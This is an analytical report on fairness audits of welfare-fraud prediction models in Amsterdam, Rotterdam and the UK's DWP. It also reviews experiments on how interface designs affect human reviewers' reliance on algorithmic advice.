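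Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

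Dividing a group's published false positive share by its published false positive rate gives the share of its applications that were sound, and the remainder is the base rate of applications that warranted investigation. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, so 53% of applications were sound and 47% warranted investigation. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.40, so 40% were sound and 60% warranted investigation.

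Among people with sound applications, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch person as a Dutch person, which can be read as bias against non-Dutch people. However, its flags were correct for two in three of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, compared with three in five of the Dutch applicants, so on that measure it was biased against Dutch people.

In Chouldechova's equation, the difference in base rates alone would account for roughly the whole factor of 1.7. The higher true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants raises the ratio by a third, and the higher precision lowers it by about a quarter. The defence therefore depends heavily on the base rates, which reflect officials' judgments about what was worth investigating, including any bias in them.

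Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Spreading the burden evenly is a reasonable priority when a mistake can lead to a home visit, but the false positive share understated the disparity for people with sound applications. The false positive shares differed by 29% and the false positive rates by 70%, because sound applications were less common among non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, that group's false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

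### What reweighting achieved

The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The caseworkers were also biased, but in a different direction. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was supposed to improve.

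The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse for the other cases. When the city tested the retrained model, the two groups had almost the same false positive share.

Other gaps remained or grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. This is to be expected, since flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and the new model flagged them only on stronger evidence. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, who had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged.

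Reweighting here reduced bias on one definition but increased it on another. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole and says it always happens, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

### The 2023 pilot

In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam piloted the retrained model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register lists it as running from April to July.

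The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers chose themselves.

Investigations may have increased because the model was trained on data in which suspicion was common and was then used on a population in which it was rare. Suppose 7% of ordinary applications really needed investigation, and the error rates for Dutch applicants in the table still held. The model would flag 0.07 × 44% + 0.93 × 26%, or about 27% of applications, almost four times as many as needed it. This is only an illustration, since ordinary sound applications may be easier to recognise than ones that investigators had already picked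 out. But it shows why a threshold of 0.56 could be far too low outside the training data. The city could have raised the threshold without retraining the model.

The audit could not establish why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed in the 15 months since the earlier test, in which case the weights may have corrected for a pattern that no longer existed. Small numbers over three months may have exaggerated the gaps. The reviewers may also have contributed, because their findings determined which flags counted as wrong. If they accepted doubtful flags on men more readily than on women, the model would appear biased against women.

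Automation bias weakens any audit that treats reviewers' findings as the truth, because when a reviewer defers to a wrong flag, it is recorded as correct. The published results do not show how often this happened, or whether the information about each label helped staff reject wrong flags. A count of wrong flags by group exposed the reversal.

Amsterdam also had no way to tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly, because the model had completely replaced their screening. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed that comparison and exposed fewer people to an unproven system.

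The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it abandoned the whole project the following autumn. According to Lighthouse Reports, people involved drew different lessons. They disagreed partly about whether responsible development can deliver what it promises, and partly about whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights however carefully a city builds them. One failed pilot cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that good results on old applications are weak evidence of how a model will perform on new ones. The city deserves credit for continuing to measure results after launch, which a less careful office might not have done, and for stopping when the results were bad.

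The Municipality of Amsterdam last changed its public register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but does not give the pilot's results. It still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations as advantages.

### Rotterdam's unused bias test

Rotterdam took far fewer precautions. Between 2017 and 2021 it ranked all its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones each year. Lighthouse Reports describes a model with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city evaluated the model itself and found it only 50% better than random selection at detecting fraud.

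The developers had written a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The internal handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. The city said it suspended the model after separate internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. By then, the city had used the model to select people for investigation for four years.

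In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the journalists from getting the records of individual applicants. In Rotterdam they had both the records and the model, so they could run all their tests themselves. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and compared the scores, so any difference had to come from the gender input. They repeated this for other inputs and found that being a woman, being a parent, being young and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. Scoring people on their Dutch is legally sensitive because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

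The journalists could show that the model gave women higher risk scores, but without outcomes by group they could not show whether its flags on women were wrong more often than its flags on men. The training data were also unrepresentative of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. The journalists had these data only because the city, after refusing to release them, accidentally sent charts whose underlying code contained the records.

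### DWP's assessment of its advances model

People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a loan against their benefit, to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has scored these requests with a machine-learning model and referred the riskiest to an official, who approves or refuses them. In July 2025, DWP published a fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025.

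The assessment compares groups on two measures. The first is how often the model referred them, which corresponds to statistical parity. The second is how often an official refused the advance after a referral, which corresponds to precision because DWP treats a refusal as a sign that the referral was correct. The assessment divides each group's rate by the rate for the largest group. DWP borrows the four-fifths rule and calls a disparity "notable" if this ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

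| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
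| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Age is the only protected characteristic in the table. DWP asks claimants about others, such as ethnicity, but answering is optional, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant people have answered. Too few of the people the model rated as high-risk had done so. The table's other groupings cannot substitute for protected characteristics. For instance, reporting an illness does not necessarily mean that someone is legally disabled. DWP also could not check combinations of protected characteristics, because it could analyse only one.

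The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1% of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more troubling because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet officials were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. DWP concluded that for the older groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

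The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but officials refused both groups at similar rates after referral (the ratio of 0.97 was not significantly different from 1). This result is fair if judged by precision, but not by Amsterdam's measure. When precision is equal, wrong referrals rise in proportion to total referrals, so non-UK nationals were also about 2.3 times as likely to face a mistaken check.

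DWP tests fairness by checking whether the two measures are "consistent". It judged the results for couples and for people reporting an illness to be good because both ratios were below 1. This test can hide a problem because it considers only whether each ratio is above or below 1, not how far. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and half of those referrals are correct. It would then refer 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and only 12% of those referrals would be correct. That makes 50 mistaken referrals of single claimants and 73 of couples. Couples would be worse off on this count as long as more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct. DWP did not publish that percentage, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case.

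Six of the eight referral ratios were notable under the four-fifths rule, but a notable ratio does not automatically trigger any action. DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination", decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and kept using it in the meantime.

### Referrals without a score or a reason

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) protects against automation bias by withholding information from the reviewer. Officials do not see a risk score, and they do not know that a referral came from the model. Some of the cases they receive are chosen at random from those the model rated as low-risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's December 2025 entry under the British transparency standard, presents this as a safeguard against human bias.

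Hiding the score from officials is sound in principle, because an official who does not know about a score cannot defer to it and has to find a reason for refusal in the evidence. It would also remove the effect in the Greek grading experiment, where teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI. Blinding also makes DWP's precision figures more credible than Amsterdam's, because the flag is less likely to have influenced the refusals.

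How well blinding works depends on the mix of random and model-selected cases. If 95 of every 100 cases came from the model, officials would soon learn that most of their files were suspect. DWP has not published the share of random cases or a comparison of blinded officials with officials who saw the score, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Blinding also does not correct for an official's own prejudices. If officials refuse non-UK nationals on weaker evidence, the equal refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals could conceal a model that refers non-UK nationals too readily.

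Not telling officials which cases the model sent also has drawbacks. An explanation that pointed to a specific inconsistency, such as two different addresses, might help an official check the file faster than searching unaided. Officials also cannot notice the model repeating a mistake, which leaves that job entirely to the analysts who compile the statistics. If Ana applied for an advance and asked why her request had been held up, the official handling it could not tell her.

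An EU office that copied this design would have to reconcile it with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output. The office could perhaps have a separate team oversee the system and still hide the score from caseworkers. Under British law, the design probably helps DWP, because officials who never see the score can hardly adopt it without thinking.

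DWP can also use the random cases to estimate how much fraud it misses, because they include requests that the model would have let through. Most welfare offices cannot make this estimate. DWP also combines low-risk and high-risk requests into a control sample, and reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as this sample at finding fraud. The assessment describes the two groups as combined "in equal proportions". This must mean that DWP draws the same fraction of each group, because the model could be at most twice as effective as a sample that was half high-risk.

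### The department's defence and its critics' case

DWP's case for referrals starts with the alternatives. Doing nothing would leave public money open to theft. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, permanent secretary Schofield (2025) recalls that an earlier wave of fraud involved around 100,000 false requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. Checking everyone would burden every honest claimant, as compulsory face-to-face appointments once did. A referral is a mild intrusion by comparison. Honest claimants whom officials approved after a referral waited a median of one day longer, and people who are refused can still ask again and receive Universal Credit.

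The department also warns against treating the ratios as evidence of each group's honesty. Fraudsters lie about who they are, so a false request may place them in the wrong group. This is a good reason not to conclude that foreigners cheat more, but an honest foreign claimant whose request resembles the false ones still faces the extra check.

Critics question whether the model achieves enough to justify this. In his letter, Schofield disclosed that it had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that the figures raised questions about whether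 the tool was proportionate.

Schofield responds that better controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud indirectly. DWP's estimate of fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and DWP infers them from its wider fraud statistics because it has no random checks designed to measure fraud in advances. The model may well deter some fraudsters, but these estimates do not measure its effect separately from that of the other controls.

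DWP says the model is about three times as effective as random selection, but it doesn't give the share of referrals that were correct. If 2% of a random sample were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as effective would be correct for 5.8% of the people it referred and wrong for the other 94%.

The other main complaint is secrecy. DWP withheld 17 fields from its transparency record, including the data it used and the type of model, because it said the details could help criminals. That concern is legitimate for the exact inputs, but it is much harder to see how a fraudster could exploit the error rate for each age group. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which summarises the civil liberties group's report, says about a million people a year go through the model and calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. According to Trendall, Amnesty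 International told Parliament that DWP might have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because the department lacks the data to test for bias by race or gender.

Amnesty identifies the largest gap in the assessment, though "untestable" may be too strong. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could explore using aggregated official statistics, as auditors did for the points table used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency.

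A pause would be justified if the disparities by age were causing serious harm. DWP's figures on delay suggest that most people are not seriously harmed, but the figures cover only people whom officials eventually approved. They exclude honest people whom officials refused, who are likely to be short of money for food or rent. Until DWP has rechecked a sample of refusals, its case for continuing to use the model while retraining it depends on the assumption that officials rarely refuse honest people.

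In 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked at the model after hearing concerns about discrimination by nationality. DWP showed it classified information, partly during a site visit. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. IMA closed the case in August without further action.

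The finding rules out the crudest form of discrimination, but it does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can produce such a gap through proxies. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. Because the evidence is classified, nobody else can check how it reconciled this conclusion with the published ratio. DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals, so the ratio for EU citizens could be lower. DWP gave a later account of how well the model works in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published in September.

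### What owners and outsiders can each establish

| Audit | Access | What it could measure | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, by journalists | The model and its training data | How each input changes a score | Whether flags were wrong more often for some groups |
| Amsterdam, by journalists | The model, plus counts by group that the city produced with their code | All four fairness measures, before and after reweighting and in the pilot | Individual cases, and the accuracy of the city's counts |
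| Advances model, by DWP | Live referrals and officials' decisions | Referral rates and precision by age and nationality | Gaps by sex, ethnicity or disability |
| Advances model, by the IMA | Classified briefings | Whether nationality is a risk factor | Any evidence that the public could verify |

The agency that owns a fraud model has the data on outcomes, and only it can order checks on random cases, as DWP does, or stop the system, as Amsterdam did. But it also chooses the audit's measures and decides what counts as a good result. The choice of measure matters because the ratios in DWP's consistency test would look worse under the measure that Amsterdam adopted. An agency can also choose not to audit for bias. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

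Outsiders can choose less flattering measures and publish whatever they find, provided that someone gives them access. Journalists contacted dozens of cities for the Rotterdam investigation, and Rotterdam gave them the most access. Even full access to a model does not replace data on outcomes, which privacy law often prevents anyone outside the welfare office from seeing.

Amsterdam reached a practical compromise with the journalists. The journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and shared only the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that other public bodies could adopt this arrangement. It requires trust because a dishonest office could invent the totals, but the journalists saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

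A more damaging problem was that the city could not recreate the split between its training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. If an office stored a fixed copy of each model, along with the data and labels used to build and test it, an auditor could repeat the original analysis exactly.

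## Tested alternatives to showing an explanation

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tries to protect officials' judgment by hiding which referrals came from its model. Other designs show officials the advice but change when they see it, what form it takes, or what they must do before accepting it. Researchers have tested several of these designs, mostly on members of the public and occasionally on doctors.

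### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think a problem through before they can accept an easy answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons for it, but misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. Under cognitive forcing,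 participants either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion and reasons at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

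Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases they found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe cognitive forcing as reducing reliance on both wrong and correct advice in this experiment. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. None of the three versions of cognitive forcing clearly worked better than the others.

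Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An office that chose a design by surveying staff might therefore reject the more effective one. On the full task, the improvement was significant only among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so this is weak evidence that forcing helps only some people.

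*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people AI advice before and after they made their own judgment, in a setting closer to public decisions. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgment.

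The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prison officials use to assess the risk of reoffending. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rates as high-risk reoffend. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, much of this agreement might have occurred without the tool. An office could measure how much by recording officials' judgments before showing them the assessment.

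Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog* also reports its own test, in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without protection, people made the choice the chatbot promoted 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, but the same warnings had no detectable benefit when people also had to write a response to them. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result is still a reason for an office to test a mandatory "explain your decision" box before relying on it.

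A milder form of cognitive forcing shows only part of the AI's reasoning, so the person has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in studies of route-finding and text correction. In both tasks, people could check the answer themselves, which is often impossible with a prediction about a person's future.

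Having officials decide before they see the model's output is easiest to introduce where they already assess every case, as in bail or asylum. In a fraud office that opens only flagged files, officials know the model's conclusion as soon as they receive a file. The office could mix in random files, as DWP does, but staff would then have more files to check.

### Descriptions and counter-arguments

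A system could describe what it found without recommending what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. They had to send medical help or, if they thought the caller might become violent, contact the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the caller as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

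Participants' decisions were unbiased without AI advice. A biased AI that recommended an action led them to call the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased.

This is some of the best evidence for an alternative design, because the experiment included professionals and measured discrimination directly. However, the calls were fictional, and the result depended on participants starting out unbiased. A vague flag might have little effect on a fair reviewer but confirm a prejudiced reviewer's suspicions. In a benefits office, a description such as "the two addresses on this claim differ" would give the reviewer something to check, whereas "high risk" or "investigate" would not.

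An AI system could also show officials the evidence for and against a conclusion and let them weigh it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested part of this idea by adding reasons why a recommendation might be wrong. Each participant answered 30 questions, learned the correct answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

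Doctors' trust strongly affected how they used the AI's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Showing counter-arguments only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and made final decisions more accurate. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, but the researchers tested it only on laypeople.

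The doctors' results come from groups of just 20. The design requires a measure of how much each person trusts the AI, and the researchers could not infer this accurately enough from behaviour. Officials would therefore have to rate their trust after every file, and few would learn as quickly as these participants whether they had been right. The participants still saw a recommendation, so the experiment does not show what would happen if balanced evidence replaced it.

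### Warnings and training on known errors

An office could train reviewers on files that contain known mistakes and tell them after each file what they missed. This would teach them which kinds of advice to distrust, something a general warning about automation bias cannot do.

The closest test with AI is *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments on classifying images of tissue samples. In the main design, participants judged 60 images with an AI's help and then 25 without it, so the researchers could see whether they repeated the AI's mistakes on their own. Warning people about errors reduced the bias they acquired from the AI. This gives some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness. But in the hiring and lending experiment for the European Commission, a warning that the AI might lead people to discriminate did not stop it from shifting their choices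 towards men.

Evidence on training people to resist their own biases is also mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals given this training made fewer errors in written cases about bipolar disorder. Another study found that training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Neither study involved AI.

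Feedback alone is probably not enough, since the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study received it after every case and still accepted many wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. Feedback based on wrong answers can also do harm. For example, a benefits office that treated past enforcement decisions as the correct answers would teach reviewers any bias in those decisions. The office would need independent staff to recheck old files before using them for training.

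### Showing uncertainty

Many systems can display a confidence level with each prediction. This is meant to help officials accept high-confidence predictions more readily and check low-confidence ones more carefully. In the experiment with law school admission questions described earlier, students who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its errors but accepted fewer of its correct answers, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

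Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs for meal planning with diabetes. People became more accurate with an AI that displayed its confidence, but not with one that asked them questions to prompt reflection. Each design had only 18 participants, so this is weak evidence that confidence displays work better than questions.

Uncertainty matters even if nobody displays it, because two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences in a field experiment at a selective American university. The researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models used the same inputs and method, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they gave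 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced the score and saw no measure of uncertainty. The experiment therefore tests whether the arbitrary choice between two reasonable models changes who gets in, not the effect of displaying uncertainty.

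Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect did not consistently grow when the models disagreed more.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore cannot exclude an effect that applicants would care about.

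The result is reassuring about these officers, who read essays and recommendation letters and treated the score as a rough guide. The experiment cannot show whether they discounted small differences in the score or mostly ignored it. The result is less reassuring for a welfare office that opens only files scoring above a threshold, where the choice of model can determine whether Ana is investigated, before any official can exercise judgment.

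### Withholding or flagging uncertain advice

An office can also act on uncertainty itself. Under selective abstention, the system withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, and the official decides alone. Under selective friction, the official still sees the prediction, along with a warning that it is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse both under British law. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

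H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated probability. Entropy peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. If an office intervened whenever entropy was at least 0.9, it would withhold or flag predictions with p between about 0.32 and 0.68.

Ana's score of 0.84 has an entropy of 0.63, so neither design would protect her. No claim scoring above her office's threshold of 0.8 would count as uncertain under this rule. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and a model trained on biased labels can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

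Selective abstention can also affect groups differently. A model may have less reliable information about people with short or incomplete records, who often belong to already disadvantaged groups. Suppose 30% of recent immigrants' claims and 10% of other claims fall in the uncertain range. The rule would then send immigrants' claims to an unaided official three times as often. These immigrants might wait longer, and their results might depend more on which official they got. Sargeant and colleagues cite research showing that withholding uncertain predictions can widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

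Either design could therefore be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think friction is easier to defend than abstention, because the official keeps the information and gains a reason to examine it carefully.

That seems right where the prediction is useful. But friction would put warnings on immigrants' claims more often, and a busy official could think "uncertain" describes the claimant instead of the model. Abstention could benefit a group if officials judged its members more fairly without the model. Sargeant and colleagues base their analysis on hypothetical cases in consumer credit and reoffending, and accept that it is uncertain whether friction improves decisions in practice. An office that tries either design should record how often it affects each group and what happens to those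 people afterwards.

### Comparison of the designs

| Design | What tests found | Participants | Tested with public officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or requesting advice | Fewer AI errors followed on one measure; no gain in overall accuracy | Laypeople | Not in these experiments |
| A descriptive flag instead of a recommendation | A biased AI no longer biased decisions | Clinicians and laypeople | Not in this experiment |
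| Counter-arguments when trust is high | Less over-reliance and better decisions | Laypeople and small groups of doctors | Not in this experiment |
| Warnings about AI error | People acquired less of the AI's bias | Laypeople | Not in these experiments |
| Confidence figures | Mixed results | Mostly laypeople and students | Not in these experiments |
| Withholding or flagging uncertain advice | Legal analysis only; effect on reviewers unknown | None | No |
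| Hiding the source of a referral | No published comparison | DWP officials | In use, but not tested |

The descriptive flag looks the most promising for preventing discrimination, and an office needs few resources to try it. More than one experiment supports deciding first, but it takes much more staff time.

### Reviewers who miss the largest errors

Under many rules, a reviewer can let most advice through as long as they stop the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this in an online experiment with 292 participants, mostly students. Participants predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

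Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, but they changed those with the largest errors slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%). They also made smaller changes to those recommendations. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, slightly worse than the 17.4 points for participants who could not make changes.

One likely reason is that participants saw only the nine facts about each pupil that the model had used. The largest errors presumably concerned pupils whose results did not fit their profiles, and nothing on the screen would have identified those pupils. Officials can do better when they know more than the model. Lee and colleagues cite a trial of student advising at Georgia State University in which an estimated two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

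This matters for laws that give people human review only if they ask for it. A second official who rereads the same data may be no better at spotting a serious error than the first. Review on request has one advantage over routine monitoring because the affected person often knows what is wrong. Ana could point out that her childcare centre is next to the hospital where she works. To use what she knows, the office has to tell her what it doubts, accept new evidence and let the reviewer change the decision. It also has to check some decisions that nobody contested, since many people with a good case never object.

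### Proof before deployment

Sele and Chugunova also found that people chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when they had to accept its output, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But this human oversight made the final predictions slightly worse.

Ben Green, who co-wrote the risk score experiment with Chen described earlier, sees this as a general danger. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that rules should stop presuming that oversight works, and that an agency should have to show that its proposed oversight works as claimed before deploying a system. As Lee and colleagues summarise his case, governments have repeatedly used oversight requirements to legitimise algorithms without fixing their underlying problems.

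The experiments give this argument considerable support. Reviewers often miss errors, and designs that sound sensible, such as written reflection, can fail. Green's proposal would also move the burden of proof to the agency, which, unlike a claimant, has the files, the staff and the power to run a test.

The main practical objection is that these tests need many cases. An office would need about 390 wrong flags in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen raises the share reviewers catch from 50% to 60%. The invented office, which wrongly flags 90 of every 1,000 claims, would have to process about 8,700 claims to get that many. A large agency could do this in weeks, but a small town could not. Towns that use the same software could run a joint test, or the supplier could pay for one.

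A test before launch can also become outdated, as happened in Amsterdam when the model's bias reversed during the pilot. Agencies would need to repeat the test on live cases and after major changes to the model, the screen or the workload. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) makes a milder proposal for American fraud examiners. Agencies would use pilots and audits to study how staff actually use AI scores, as well as whether the model is accurate.

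### Dignity, accountability and appeal

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. Someone who is about to lose the money for their rent may reasonably want a person to hear them first. A named official can answer for the decision before a court or a parliament, and can consider circumstances that the rules and the model do not cover. Sele and Chugunova list human agency, accountability and legal safeguards alongside quality control as reasons for keeping a person involved. Their participants generally liked technology, but when asked how often a person should monitor important algorithmic decisions, their answers averaged 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

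This is a strong argument against abolishing human review whenever it fails to improve accuracy, but it does not refute Green's proposal. An agency can keep a reviewer to respect people's dignity or allow appeals without claiming that the reviewer makes a biased model safe, but it should have to prove that claim if it makes it.

An office must also meet certain conditions to serve these other purposes. An official who approves dozens of flags an hour without contacting anyone does little for claimants' dignity, and one who cannot override the system is a poor choice to hold accountable for it. Appeals need a reviewer who can consider new evidence, which the South African grant system did not allow. An office can check for these features by recording how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they hear from the affected person, and how often new evidence changes the result.
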